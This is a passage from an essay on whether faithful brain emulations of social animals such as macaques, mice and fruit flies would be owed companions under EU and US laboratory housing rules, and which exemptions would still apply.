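The European rule on social housing presumes that a species is social until someone shows otherwise. The reason for that presumption also applies to emulated animals. If a laboratory wrongly leaves an animal alone, nobody may ever find out, whereas giving it a companion it does not need visibly increases the computing bill.

But the presumption is reasonable only if evidence can overturn it. Sandberg told Ars Technica that emulations should receive the same treatment as the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". He gave the example of electrical activity unlike the real animal's, which would mean the simulation was not close at all. If the activity looked like an epileptic seizure, he thought there would probably be no consciousness, but that this was closer to something worrying.

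By that standard, the fly models of 2026 do not qualify for the presumption. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, odours activated far too many cells until the researchers adjusted the model, and fewer than half of the nerve pathways they tested passed outright. A laboratory can therefore ethically run the model without companions.

### The objection from biology

Perhaps no program could feel lonely, however accurate it was. Chomanski describes a version of this objection by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who published a critique of emulation in 2022. Mandelbaum questions functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what a system does and how its parts interact, not on what it is made of. If consciousness arises from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, copying their wiring and firing would not reproduce it.

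If the chemistry matters because of what it does, a more detailed emulation could reproduce its effects, and this objection would rule out only crude emulations. If the physical chemicals themselves matter, no emulation on a computer could ever be conscious, just as a simulated storm never makes anything wet. The case for giving emulated animals company would then fail, unless something other than consciousness gives an animal moral claims.

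Bostrom and Shulman hold the opposite view, that the right kind of computation can produce conscious experience in silicon as well as in cells, and that a sufficiently accurate human brain emulation would be conscious. However, they say they are not ready to endorse these propositions with confidence. Their principle against discrimination by substrate, the material a mind runs on, does not settle the matter either. It grants equal moral status to two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience, but the objector disputes that an emulated macaque has the same experience as a biological one.

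*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, a forum post, contains a human version of the argument from inheritance. Humans matter morally because of their mental states, emulations would copy the computations that produce those states, and so emulations would matter too. According to the post, this argument will not persuade anyone who rejects functionalism. A separate objection in one reply is that an emulation that knew it was an emulation might stop seeing its pain as a useful warning, and its attitudes would drift away from those of the original person.

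An emulated macaque presumably would not know that it was an emulation, so this kind of drift is less of a concern for animals. But it could also drift by learning. After a long time alone, it might start to avoid other macaques, and a laboratory might conclude that it no longer needed them. The isolated zebrafish described above also avoided company, but their brains showed that they had not become solitary fish.

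There is no agreed test for consciousness, so how much weight to give the biological view is a matter of judgement. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of recent work on moral concern for both, describes the theories of consciousness as "intimidatingly various" and the methods as dubious. It also notes that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is necessary or sufficient for moral status. It is therefore hard to be sure whether an emulated macaque would need company. The biological view is a good reason to give an emulated macaque less moral weight than a living one, but not a strong enough reason to give it none.

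### Replacing live animals

Many people want emulated animals so that laboratories can stop using living ones. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), an introduction to a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect copy of an animal in a computer as "the ideal lab animal". If every emulated macaque needed a companion, a committee's approval and regular inspections, a laboratory might keep using living monkeys, which would defeat the purpose of the rules.

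This objection concerns how burdensome the conclusion would be and doesn't challenge the premises. A need still exists when it is inconvenient to meet. IEET's introduction also raises the possibility that an experiment too painful to do on a living animal might be too painful to do on its emulation.

For some research, the objection undermines itself. An emulated macaque used to study depression after the loss of a companion is useful only if it responds to loss as a macaque does, and an emulation that does so meets the second premise. A cruder model would raise no such concern, but it would not replace the monkey in that study. *Can software suffer?*, Cision's press summary of Sandberg's paper, lists whether emulations are accurate enough to be worthwhile scientific tools alongside whether they can suffer. The two questions are closely linked in research on social behaviour and mood.

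For other research, scientists can avoid the problem by emulating only part of the animal. A study of how the visual cortex detects edges probably does not need the circuits that make a macaque seek company. If scientists emulated only the visual system, the argument for providing a companion would not apply. A rule limited to emulations that reproduce the social circuits would exempt most of this work and give researchers a reason not to emulate more of an animal than they need.

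Company might also improve the science. If a living macaque in a pair sleeps and behaves differently from one who lives alone, an emulation that runs alone will at best reproduce the lone macaque. Scientists who used a faithful emulation of a single fly to study how flies normally sleep would be measuring the sleep of an isolated fly.

The objection is right that the rules could harm living animals. If they made emulations so expensive that laboratories went back to living macaques, they would protect animals that may feel nothing and harm animals that almost certainly do feel. A precautionary rule has to count that harm. But emulations would not spare living animals right away. In his 2013 talk, Sandberg noted that scientists will probably have to experiment on living animals to make accurate simulations.

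### Animal rules as a guide

Bostrom and Shulman expect digital minds to reach a moral status comparable to that of animals before they reach one comparable to that of humans. They think these minds should ideally have protections similar to those people ought to give animals, which they consider stronger than what farm animals actually get. But they also argue that beings with equal moral status may need different treatment, because their interests differ or their substrates make different things possible.

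Bostrom made the same point about research in 2018. He suggested that something like the three Rs might guide work on some digital minds. The three Rs are replacing animals in experiments, reducing their number, and refining methods, including housing, to limit suffering. But he warned that rules that suit animals may not suit digital minds, and expected the differences to create opportunities as well as difficulties.

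This warning applies least to the needs of emulated animals, because those needs would come from a real animal. We have reason to think that a faithful emulation of a macaque wants another macaque nearby, but no particular reason to think that a chatbot wants another chatbot. The warning applies more to the rules designed to meet those needs. A minimum standard of company for living macaques reflects cage sizes, the cost of keeping monkeys and the risk of wounds, as well as how much company macaques want. An emulated macaque that inherits the need in full is therefore owed company that meets the need equally well, but not necessarily the same minimum standard.

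Bostrom and Shulman also think there may be less excuse for harming digital minds than for harming animals. Writing about computer characters in entertainment, they point out that people may be able to design digital minds that achieve the same goals without suffering. A programmer might be able to alter an emulated macaque so that it is happy alone, which a breeder cannot easily do with living macaques. But Bostrom and Shulman thought government regulation would be premature given how little anyone knew, and preferred research, voluntary steps and a pilot project.

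Chomanski explains why relying on goodwill may be risky. He borrows a definition on which one being is vulnerable to another if it needs something that only the other can provide and the other is free to withhold. An emulated macaque in an empty simulated room fits this definition well. A living macaque in a single cage can at least call to her neighbours, but the emulated one has no neighbours unless the person running the program creates them.

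Chomanski is not convinced that existing animal law would help, though. The Animal Welfare Act excludes most laboratory rats and mice, and lawmakers could exclude some emulated animals just as easily. He also cites scholars who think officials enforce the Act too weakly, and one who thinks it is bad for animals. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of mistreated emulated animals and keep part of the damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse but also, as he admits, a financial interest in the abuse taking place. American campaigners have struggled to get courts to hear their cases about living monkeys, so Congress would probably have to create this right to sue explicitly.

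### Testing for the need

Researchers could test whether an emulation has reproduced the need for company by running the same emulated animal with and without a companion and checking whether being alone changes it in the ways it changes the living animal. No such test seems to have been published. Flies are the obvious place to start because the findings in living flies are so specific. A faithful emulated fly should sleep less and eat more after about a week alone, but not after one day. The researchers would need to fix the model's settings beforehand, since tuning the model to produce this result would make the test uninformative.

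Researchers could also check whether isolation affects the emulation through the same mechanism as in the living animal. Activating certain neurons in briefly isolated living flies makes them behave like long-isolated ones, and activating the same neurons in an emulated fly should do the same. Living zebrafish avoid company after isolation, and a drug that lowers serotonin activity reverses this. If an emulated zebrafish also avoided company after isolation, and a simulated version of the drug reversed it, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

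Two comparisons would help to rule out modelling errors. One is with a version of the emulation whose connections have been shuffled, a control that Minnick and colleagues used for their fly. If the shuffled version became just as restless when alone, the restlessness would be an artefact. The other is with a solitary species. An emulated adult Syrian hamster should not get worse without company. If it did, something in the simulated world would probably be distressing every animal in it.

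A macaque would be a harder test because the effects are more varied. An accurate emulation should hunch more in the weeks after losing its companions, show less abnormal behaviour when it has a partner, and, if it is a rhesus macaque, benefit less from touching a partner through bars than from sharing a cage. A match on all of these would be hard to explain unless the emulation had copied most of what makes a macaque social, whereas a match on one would be weak evidence because hunching, for example, can have many causes.

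The test raises an ethical concern because it exposes the emulated animal to the harm in question. Under Sandberg's principle, a laboratory would have to justify the test as it would justify isolating the living animal. Starting with flies and keeping the runs short would reduce the concern. Researchers could use existing data for the comparison, so they would not have to isolate any more living monkeys.

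Passing every test would not show that the emulation felt lonely. Sandberg told Live Science that the way to learn more might be to build a human emulation and ask it whether it was conscious and in pain. But an accurate copy of a human brain would presumably say yes even if consciousness depended on biology, because it would copy whatever makes people say yes. A clear failure would be more informative. If an emulated fly slept and ate the same amount with or without company, and the relevant neurons behaved the same way, that would be the sort of countervailing evidence that Sandberg's principle allows for, and the laboratory could reasonably keep the fly without company.

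## Applying the rule to emulated social and solitary animals

Suppose the inheritance argument is right, so that a faithful emulation needs whatever company the living animal needs, and that European lawmakers extended their housing rule to emulated animals without changing its wording. The main sentence of the rule requires animals that are not "naturally solitary" to live "in stable groups of compatible individuals". No law applies this rule to emulations, so its requirements for an emulated rhesus macaque, female mouse, Syrian hamster and fruit fly are inferred below, mostly from evidence on living animals.

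### The macaque

Rhesus macaques live in groups, so an emulated one would need at least one companion in her simulated enclosure whenever she was running. Running her alone for a long time would match one of the Directive's examples of a severe procedure, the prolonged isolation of a social animal.

Finding a compatible companion could take several attempts. Stull, Heagerty and Coleman (2022), in *Video Conference Technology as a Tool for Pair Introduction in Rhesus Macaques*, followed 42 pairs of macaques at a primate centre in Oregon. Staff had chosen the partners for their age, weight and temperament and introduced them in steps, but 14 pairs were aggressive as soon as they met and never lived together. If emulated macaques are faithful to real ones, a laboratory should expect about one in three pairings to fail.

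A living macaque who loses a fight usually has wounds that staff can see, but an emulated macaque can show only the injuries that her body model simulates. If her skin cannot tear but her pain receptors still fire, a bite may hurt her without leaving a mark. Staff would then have to notice that she was avoiding her partner or missing meals. They could also look for signs of pain in her simulated neurons, which is easier than recording from a living monkey's brain.

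A laboratory could save the states of both emulated animals before an introduction and restore them if they fought. This would erase the memory of the fight and any lasting injury, but the fight would still have happened. *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates* points out that every introduction causes some stress and may end badly. A laboratory that tried 20 partners and kept only the successful run could have put its macaque through 19 frightening meetings that she does not remember. An inspector should therefore count every attempt, including those the laboratory deleted.

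Emulation makes the rule easier to follow in one way. Many real facilities are short of space, but a larger simulated enclosure needs little extra computing. A laboratory could therefore give an emulated pair far more space than the European minimum, with barriers to hide behind and several escape routes. Most of the extra computing would go to simulating the second monkey.

### The female mouse

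Female mice seldom fight seriously, so compatibility is less of a problem for them. It is harder to ensure that an emulated mouse's brain registers her companion. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult sisters who had lived together and kept them alone for up to five days. When the sisters were reunited, those who had been alone longer sought more contact, much as animals eat more after a longer fast. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

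In another test, the researchers kept sisters on either side of a perforated divider for three days. The mice could hear and smell each other, but afterwards they sought about as much contact as mice who had lived alone. Mice that could not detect pheromones responded normally to isolation and reunion. When the researchers used a drug to dull the mice's sense of touch before a reunion, they took longer to satisfy their need for contact. Liu and colleagues concluded that mice need touch to tell whether they have company.

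If the model of touch were too crude, two emulated mice could therefore share a simulated nest while each mouse's brain responded as if she were alone. It is unclear whether the rule would count these mice as "socially housed". An inspector would see two mice in one enclosure, but the arrangement would defeat the rule's purpose, and the laboratory would have doubled its computing costs for nothing. The rule's requirement of contact for animals housed alone has a similar weakness, because a laboratory might provide only sound and smell, which did not satisfy the mice in this experiment.

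The need for company also differed between strains. All six strains tested sought more contact after isolation, but the response was strong in FVB/NJ mice, moderate in the common C57BL/6J strain and weak in two others. The European rule treats all strains alike, which is reasonable for a minimum standard, but the harm to a mouse wrongly left alone would probably depend on her strain.

There is also some evidence that being alone is unpleasant for a mouse. Liu and colleagues found neurons in the hypothalamus that are active while a mouse is alone and stop firing when she meets another. Mice avoided the place where the researchers artificially activated these neurons. Avoidance does not prove that the mice felt anything, but it is better evidence than a change in sleep or appetite.

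A careless attempt to switch off these neurons in an emulated mouse might stop her from seeking company but leave her feeling just as bad. In living mice, inhibiting the neurons reduced the search for company after isolation. But the neurons send signals to several brain regions, with different effects, and activating their connections to one region made mice avoid a place without changing their social behaviour. Switching them off would not satisfy the rule either, because the duty to provide company depends on the species, not on what the individual wants.

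### Copies, scripted animals and recordings

An emulated macaque or mouse could have at least four kinds of companion. The table gives inferences about how each would fare under the rule.

| Companion | Responds to the animal | Needs company itself | Requires scanning another animal | Counts as social housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of another individual | yes | yes | yes | yes, if compatible |
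| Copy of the same individual | yes | yes | no | probably, if compatible |
| Scripted animal | only as programmed | probably not | no | probably not |
| Recording | no | no | no | no |

The safest companion is an emulation of another individual, ideally a former cage mate, since two animals that got along when alive would probably still get along. But scanning destroys the brain, so making the companion kills another animal. Laboratories could kill fewer animals by scanning one compatible pair and running it many times, or by sharing emulated pairs.

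Running a second copy of the same emulation would avoid that death. But nothing is known about how an animal would treat its own copy, since no animal has met one, and even identical twins have different memories.

The closest evidence comes from mirror experiments. In *Visuotactile integration facilitates mirror-induced self-directed behavior*, Yokose, Marks and Kitamura put ink on mice's heads. Under some conditions, the mice groomed the mark more when they could see it in a mirror. They also found neurons in the hippocampus that responded to the mouse's own image. According to Neuroscience News' *Mirror Insight*, these neurons also responded to other mice of the same strain, but not of a different strain. An emulated mouse might therefore treat her copy like any other mouse of her strain. That would be good news, because mice of an inbred strain are almost genetically identical and often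 live together without trouble.

The evidence is weaker for macaques. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* bases the claim in its title on five males who lived alone and had had mirrors for most of their lives. Even a macaque who could recognise herself in a mirror would probably take her copy for another monkey, because the copy, unlike a reflection, would not move exactly when she did.

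The copies might not get along. If the original macaque was used to being dominant, each copy would remember the same victories and expect the other to give way. Copies of a more tolerant animal might do better. Since nobody knows, a laboratory should introduce copies as carefully as it would introduce strangers. Whether two copies are legally two "individuals" is also debatable. They probably should be, because they have separate bodies and start to have different experiences as soon as they meet.

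A scripted animal is a simulated body that follows programmed rules, with no emulated brain. It would take much less computing power to run, but mice may not readily accept it as a companion. In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, mice spent more time in the middle of an arena when an anaesthetised cage mate lay there than when a toy mouse did, so the right shape alone was not enough. A simulation could also give the scripted animal the right smell and warmth, but the animal might have to behave like a mouse too. *Social recognition in laboratory mice requires integration of behaviorally induced somatosensory, auditory and olfactory cues* (Haskal de la Zerda, 2022) argues that mice recognise each other by combining several kinds of cue that arise from behaviour. Humans, by contrast, can recognise a sleeping friend by sight, and other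 primates also seem able to recognise each other through a single sense.

A programmer could keep improving the script until the emulated mouse accepted the scripted one. But a scripted mouse that responded convincingly to everything might need so much internal machinery that people would ask whether it had needs of its own. The savings would also shrink as the script grew more complex.

Recordings take even fewer resources, and bonnet macaques have worked at a joystick task to watch other monkeys on video, live or recorded. But Stull and colleagues found much less interest when they gave 84 singly housed rhesus macaques a ten-minute video call with a stranger. The typical monkey attended to the screen for about 13% of the call, and 50 of the 84 showed no friendly behaviour. The session was short, the tablet was small and most of the monkeys had never used one, so this is weak evidence against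 longer calls. The same centre has set up calls between a few monkeys in its hospital and their groupmates, and these monkeys paid a great deal of attention.

In a simulation, a recording could include touch, because a laboratory could replay the signals that an emulated mouse's skin sent to her brain during an hour of grooming. Liu and colleagues' work suggests that this might reduce an isolated mouse's drive to seek company. They built on Harlow's finding that infant monkeys preferred a soft cloth substitute mother to a wire one, and let isolated mice run through a cloth-lined tunnel. After 30 crossings, FVB/NJ mice sought less contact with other mice, while an unlined tunnel made no difference. Soft touch also inhibited more than 90% of the isolation-signalling neurons that the team recorded, although they recorded only 15 in this test.

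This is the best evidence that a substitute can meet part of a social need. But C57BL/6J mice showed no preference for the cloth tunnel, so what works for one strain may not work for another. The measurements also covered only the immediate desire for contact. A replayed grooming session would continue whether or not the mouse wanted it, and she could not groom back.

Mirrors have the opposite limitation, because the image responds to everything the animal does. Slate's *Wild Things* (2014) quotes the psychologist Gordon Gallup and his colleague Stuart Capper, who wrote in 1970 that an animal has "complete control" over its reflection, which is always ready to respond when the animal is. Real companions sometimes refuse to respond, and dealing with that is part of social life. A reflection also has no smell and cannot be touched.

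Experiments giving mice mirrors have produced mixed results. Sherwin (2004), in *Mirrors as potential environmental enrichment for individually housed laboratory mice*, found that 13 of 16 mice spent less time in a cage with a mirror than in one without, though the difference was not large. Other researchers have found that mice prefer a compartment with a mirror and that mirrors reduce their response to restraint. Fuss, Richter and Steinle (2013), in *Are you real?*, found that singly housed mice given mirrors for several weeks explored more, but their anxiety and depression-like behaviour did not change.

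Mirrors may be more useful for preparing animals to live together. In *Mirror, mirror, on the wall* (Reading, Reading and Branstone, 2020), staff hung mirrors in the cages of mice for two or three days and swapped bedding between cages before putting the mice together. They reported success in 78% of groupings, compared with 16% without mirrors. The abstract does not suggest that they assigned mice to the two methods at random, so the mirrors may explain only part of the difference.

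The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations lists mirrors as environmental enrichment, in a separate paragraph from social grouping. The 2019–20 survey likewise classified video as sensory enrichment. Scripted animals and recordings should also count as enrichment for emulated animals. A laboratory could provide them alongside a companion or while looking for one, but they would not satisfy the social housing duty.

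An experiment could test whether a scripted companion meets an emulated mouse's need for social contact. A laboratory could house her with one for several days, then introduce another emulated mouse. If she sought no more contact than an emulated mouse who had lived with another, and her isolation neurons had stayed quiet while she lived with the scripted companion, the companion would have met at least that need.

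### When one partner stops running

The European rule also requires groups to be stable. Even after months in the same enclosure, a group of emulated animals may not be stable, because someone can pause, reset or delete one animal while her companion keeps running. The table shows what stability would plausibly require in each of these cases.

| What happens to the companion | What the other animal experiences | What stability would require |
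|---|---|---|
| Somebody pauses her and removes her body | a sudden absence, then a return | pausing both |
| Somebody pauses her and leaves her body | a companion who does not respond | pausing both |
| Somebody restores an earlier version | a companion who has forgotten recent events | restoring both to the same moment |
| Somebody deletes her | a permanent loss | stopping both, or finding a new companion |

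If the paused animal's body disappears, its companion goes through an ordinary separation. When they meet again, the companion has been alone for days, but no time has passed for the paused animal. This mismatch could make the reunion harder than an ordinary one.

Leaving the motionless body in the enclosure may be worse. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (2025) reports that mice sniffed and groomed an unconscious partner, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. They were more likely to do this to a familiar partner, and they stopped when it began to move again. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Mice Display Altruistic Rescue Behavior* (2025) describes a separate experiment in which mice near an anaesthetised companion showed signs of stress, which decreased when they groomed and licked it.

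Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, warns against concluding that such mice intend to revive their companions. That caution is sensible, but the risk here does not depend on the mouse's intentions. If an unresponsive companion stresses a mouse, a frozen emulation probably would too, and it would stay unresponsive, however much she groomed it, until somebody resumed the program.

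Resetting only one animal can also disrupt a pair's dominance ranking. Suppose two macaques take a week to settle which is dominant, and the laboratory then restores one to its state on the first day. Only the other would remember the outcome, so they may have to fight again. If the laboratory did this after every experiment, the same two animals would stay together but never become a stable group.

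The simplest solution is for the laboratory to pause, copy and restore the group as a unit. Researchers who want to test a drug in 100 runs should copy a pair of macaques 100 times, because copying one macaque would produce 100 isolated monkeys. Running pairs takes twice as much computing power, but a paused group uses none, and animals that are not running are presumably not lonely. A laboratory short of computing power can therefore run both animals for half as long.

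Time limits would also need rewording. If a laboratory ran an emulated dog at ten times normal speed, Europe's four-hour limit on housing a dog alone would allow the dog to spend 40 hours of simulated time alone. Limits on single housing should be measured in simulated time.

### The Syrian hamster

If Syrian hamsters count as naturally solitary, as the field evidence suggests they should, the European rule requires no companion for an emulated adult. But the European Union's annex does not settle whether they are solitary, so a cautious laboratory might run two emulated hamsters together.

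That caution could do harm, because faithful emulations of two adults should fight as living ones do. A duty to give every emulated animal a companion would force laboratories to create this conflict and pay for the extra computing. If the simulated bodies could not show wounds, the fighting might continue for a long time before anyone recognised the mistake. Scripted substitutes would not necessarily help, because an emulated hamster would treat a convincing one as an intruder.

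The exception should apply only to adults. Young hamsters need their mother, so a hamster's age at scanning matters. An emulated ten-day-old pup running by itself would be missing its mother, even though adult hamsters live alone.

Emulations are usually run one animal at a time, which meets an adult hamster's social needs but not her other needs. The annex requires laboratories to provide enough space and complexity for a wide range of normal behaviour, some control and choice, and suitable bedding or sleeping structures. These duties apply to solitary animals too. A wild hamster digs a burrow, stores food in it and marks her surroundings with scent, none of which an emulated hamster can do in an empty simulated room with a flat floor.

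The minimum legal cage for a living hamster is a little larger than a sheet of A4 paper. There is no reason to copy that size in a simulation, where extra floor space takes little computing power. Loose earth that a hamster can dig would be harder to simulate, so the computing power a laboratory saves by not emulating a companion might have to go toward a better burrow.

Smell is the least certain need. A wild hamster lives apart from other hamsters but still comes across their scent, from which she may learn where they are and whether they are ready to mate. An emulated hamster in a scentless world lacks that information, and it is unknown whether she would miss it. However, constant exposure to an unfamiliar hamster's scent might alarm her. A sensible compromise would be to put scent marks in one part of the enclosure and let her avoid them, though neither law would require this.

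### The fruit fly and the choice of default

Neither law covers living fruit flies, so extending either to emulated ones would be a large step. If lawmakers took that step, an emulated fly would probably need company under the European wording but not under the American one, because it is unclear whether wild flies are solitary or live in groups.

Even under the European wording, it is unclear what company a fly should have, since wild flies do not live in stable groups. An arena where flies can meet at food and leave freely would be closer to how they live than a fixed group. The duty could also apply only after some time alone. A single day alone did not change how living flies slept or ate, so a run of a few simulated minutes would need no companion.

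If isolation is unpleasant for flies and a laboratory runs 100,000 lone emulated flies for a simulated month each, the small harm to each adds up to a large one. If flies feel nothing, giving them companions wastes computing power, but the waste would be modest once programmers had built a shared world, because a fly model is tiny compared with a model of a mouse brain. Giving flies companions therefore comes close to the low-effort precautions that Bostrom recommends.

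The choice matters for every little-studied species, and a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Leaving aside the cost of computing, providing company is the better bet when

*p* × (harm of leaving a social animal alone) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of giving a solitary animal company),

where *p* is the chance that the species is social. If the two harms are equal, *p* has to be above one half. If wrongly leaving an animal alone is twice as bad, *p* only has to be above one third. The figures are illustrative, since nobody can measure these harms precisely.

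The European default loses one of its advantages if emulated bodies do not show injuries, because unwanted company is then harder to notice. A laboratory can compensate by giving each animal a refuge that its companion cannot enter, which is easy to add in a simulation and makes unwanted company much less harmful. If the refuge reduced that harm to a tenth of the harm of wrongful isolation, company would be the better choice whenever the chance that the species is social was above one in eleven.

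The American wording avoids forcing company on solitary animals, and it costs researchers less. But it imposes no duty until somebody has studied the species, so the people best placed to study it have a reason not to. The European wording gives a laboratory that wants to run its animals alone a reason to collect evidence about the species.

That evidence should be easier to gather for emulated animals than for wild ones. A laboratory could put two emulations in connected rooms, let each choose how close to stay, and compare them with emulations run alone. The emulations should be scanned from animals that lived in normal social surroundings, because isolation can make a social animal avoid company. For most vertebrates, the better default is therefore company with a place to retreat, until evidence shows that the species is solitary. The case is weaker for flies, because it is much less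 certain that they feel anything. The fly models of 2026 are not faithful enough to need companions, so there is time to run the comparison before better models make the question urgent.

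## Which exemptions would hold for emulated animals

A rule requiring company for emulated social animals would need exemptions, as the rules for living animals do. Laboratories would probably start with the reasons they already give for housing monkeys alone. Most of those reasons concern infection, equipment or the building, and all three would be different for an emulation. Nobody has had to decide such a case yet, so the answers in the table are inferences, and they assume an emulation faithful enough to need company.

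| Reason for single housing | Would it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-infection | no | nothing spreads between simulated bodies unless somebody programs it to |
| Urine collection | no | the program can record what each body excretes |
| Tether, jacket or implant | no | simulated dosing and recording need no hardware |
| Measuring food intake | no | the program can record who ate what |
| Illness or frailty | rarely | a programmer can repair the body, but not always the brain |
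| No partner available | rarely | the laboratory can copy, borrow or wait |
| Need at short notice | no | the laboratory can pause both animals |
| Cost, space or staff | no, but the pressure remains | a companion needs its own computing power |
| Aggression | sometimes | software can prevent wounds but not fear |
| Isolation is what the study is about | yes | company would remove what the researchers want to study |

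### Reasons that fall away

A researcher who wants to know what an infection does to a macaque's brain could simulate the infection in one emulated monkey and leave out transmission, so the monkey's partner could groom her throughout. An emulated brain is probably the wrong tool for studying how the infection spreads.

Staff separate living monkeys to collect urine or measure meals because they can't otherwise tell which monkey produced or ate what. A simulation has to compute what each body takes in, so two emulated macaques could eat from one pile and the researcher would still have a separate figure for each. A simple body model may have no kidneys. In that case the laboratory could not use the emulation to study urine, but it would still have no reason to run the animal alone.

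Tethers and implants deliver drugs or transmit signals from the animal. *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates* suggests replacing some tethers with vascular access ports, which let staff draw blood without a permanent line. Ports are hard to use when a study needs continuous dosing or very frequent samples. In an emulation, the researcher can set the drug concentration and read the activity of any simulated neuron directly, without a line that a partner could get tangled in.

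The exemption for illness might still hold in some cases. A programmer could give an emulated macaque healthy joints even if the original had arthritis, but the scan would copy a brain disorder such as epilepsy. Another monkey might react badly to the seizures, so a veterinarian might have grounds to keep the two apart.

### A missing partner and the computing bill

Lack of a partner is the most common reason for housing living monkeys alone, but it would be a weak reason for emulated monkeys. A laboratory could copy the animal or ask another laboratory for a compatible one. Sending a file would avoid the stress of moving a living monkey between laboratories, which can have large and persistent physiological effects.

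A laboratory could keep an emulated monkey paused until staff find it a partner, whereas a living monkey needs somewhere to live in the meantime. Lack of a partner is therefore a reason to delay a run, not to run the animal alone. Similarly, if two emulated monkeys started fighting at night, software could pause both until morning, whereas staff have to separate living monkeys at once.

For emulated animals, the computing needed to run a companion would replace concerns about cost, space and staff. But researchers can also study the companion, so if a study needs 100 emulated macaques, running them as 50 pairs takes about the same computing as running them alone.

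The loss is statistical. Partners influence each other, so two macaques who live together provide less information than two who have never met. For pairs, the standard correction is

effective number of animals = *N* / (1 + *r*),

where *N* is the number of animals and *r* is how closely partners resemble each other in whatever the study measures, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If *r* is 0.5, then 100 paired macaques are worth about 67 lone ones, and the laboratory would have to run 150 to make up the difference. If *r* is 1, it would have to run 200. The extra cost of company therefore lies between nothing and double, provided that the researchers can use data from both partners. If only one partner is of any use to the study, the cost does double.

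European law does not accept cost as a justification for housing animals alone, and there is no obvious reason to accept it for emulations. A laboratory without enough computing power to house its emulated animals together can run fewer of them.

### Aggression and trials on copies

The exemption for aggression should still apply to emulated animals, but only to those that have fought or frightened each other. Software could prevent wounds by stopping the run before a bite lands. But a macaque who spends an hour fleeing from a partner suffers even if she is never bitten, and the defeat may make her more fearful of the next partner.

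The laboratory could test whether two emulated animals are compatible by copying both and running the copies together. The Code of Federal Regulations requires laboratories to judge compatibility partly from "actual observations", and a trial on copies comes close to that. At the moment of copying, the copies match the originals in everything the model represents. The result is still uncertain, because a simulation with random inputs might end in grooming in one run and a fight in the next. It also goes out of date as the originals have new experiences.

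If copies of two emulated animals get along, the laboratory should keep running those copies as the pair. Introducing the originals afterwards would needlessly repeat the risk of a first meeting.

A failed trial could still do harm. Deleting the copies, like restoring two animals after a fight, would prevent the after-effects but not undo the fear, if emulations can feel fear at all. Similarly, a drug that erases a patient's memory of being awake during an operation does not make the pain they felt any less bad.

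Deleting a copy after a ten-minute trial probably adds little harm, because the original still has everything the copy had before the trial. Someone who considers the copy a separate animal from its first moment could reasonably disagree.

So failed trials matter, but a laboratory can keep them rare. About one in three introductions failed in the Oregon study of living macaques. If emulated macaques fail at the same rate with each new partner, a laboratory that stops at the first compatible partner will cause about one failed introduction for every two pairs it forms. A laboratory that tries 20 partners to find the best match will cause about seven failures and reject about a dozen compatible partners. Once a pair has settled, the laboratory can copy it for later experiments, so a single introduction could be enough for a hundred studies.

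Software could also end a bad pairing trial sooner than staff can. But macaques often threaten each other while they settle which is dominant, so a program that stopped at the first threat would reject many pairs that would have got along. Staff make a similar mistake when they separate living monkeys for not grooming.

### When isolation is the subject

Some researchers need to keep an animal alone because they are studying the effects of isolation. If a laboratory is testing how a week without other flies changes a fly's sleep, a companion would remove the cause it is testing. The exemption for such studies would apply fully to emulated animals. Laboratories might use it more often, because they would want to replace living animals with emulated ones in exactly these experiments.

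This exemption would still have limits. Only the animals in the isolated group have to be alone, since a valid comparison requires the other group to have company. The isolation also has to end when the researchers have their answer. Under the European Union's Directive, the authority must reassess every project that involves severe procedures or primates, looking at whether it achieved its aims and how much it harmed the animals. This requirement would be useful for emulated animals too, since a laboratory that learned nothing from isolating one macaque should find it harder to get permission to isolate another.

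Emulation also offers a way to isolate fewer animals. A laboratory could save and share detailed records of an isolated animal's brain activity, which other researchers could use to answer new questions. Reading the records does not run the animal. Rerunning the simulation is riskier because it might repeat whatever the animal went through.

Storage would limit this. At the one to two terabytes estimated above for a mouse brain, saving an emulated mouse's complete state every hour during a four-week isolation would take roughly 700 to 1,300 terabytes. Researchers would probably save selected signals instead and would have to choose them well.

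### "One brain simplifies the model"

Laboratories could also justify isolating an emulated animal on the grounds that one brain is simpler to model, a reason that doesn't exist for living monkeys. A single animal takes less programming, and any change in its behaviour has fewer possible causes. A committee of modellers would readily accept this reason, and the American rule requires only "scientific reasons set forth in the research proposal". But one brain is always simpler to model than two, so every project would qualify for the exemption and the rule would have no effect.

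The argument is also weaker in a simulation, where researchers can record everything a companion does, including things that nobody would record in an ordinary laboratory. They can also make a comparison that is impossible with living monkeys, by starting two runs from the same saved state of the same pair, with the same random inputs, and giving a drug in only one. Any difference between the runs then comes from the drug, including its effect on the companion's behavior.

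Existing safeguards could stop the excuse from becoming routine, but legislators would have to adapt them.

The American rule exempts "an individual nonhuman primate", so the reason for an exemption should concern a particular animal or study. Simpler software would not justify one, because it is not a fact about any particular macaque. An exemption should also state how many runs it covers, since otherwise permission to isolate one emulated macaque could cover ten thousand copies of her.

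The count matters for the Directive's limits on reusing animals. When an unused animal is available, a laboratory may normally reuse an animal only if the earlier procedures were no worse than moderate and her well-being has been "fully restored". Restoring an emulation from a saved file would seem to meet the second condition every time. If the procedures counted as moderate, a laboratory could isolate the same emulated macaque a thousand times without reaching a limit.

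The Directive requires a history file for every dog, cat and primate, which includes social information and goes with the animal when it moves to another laboratory. Software could write this file automatically for an emulated animal, but if the emulation were copied, the file would need a branch for each copy. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation, or copy it without being detected. The same person could presumably change the log, so somebody outside the laboratory should keep a copy of the log.

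Review dates, like time limits, would have to follow simulated time. Software could make reviews more reliable by pausing the animal when her exemption expires, whereas a living monkey stays alone in her cage if the veterinarian forgets the review.

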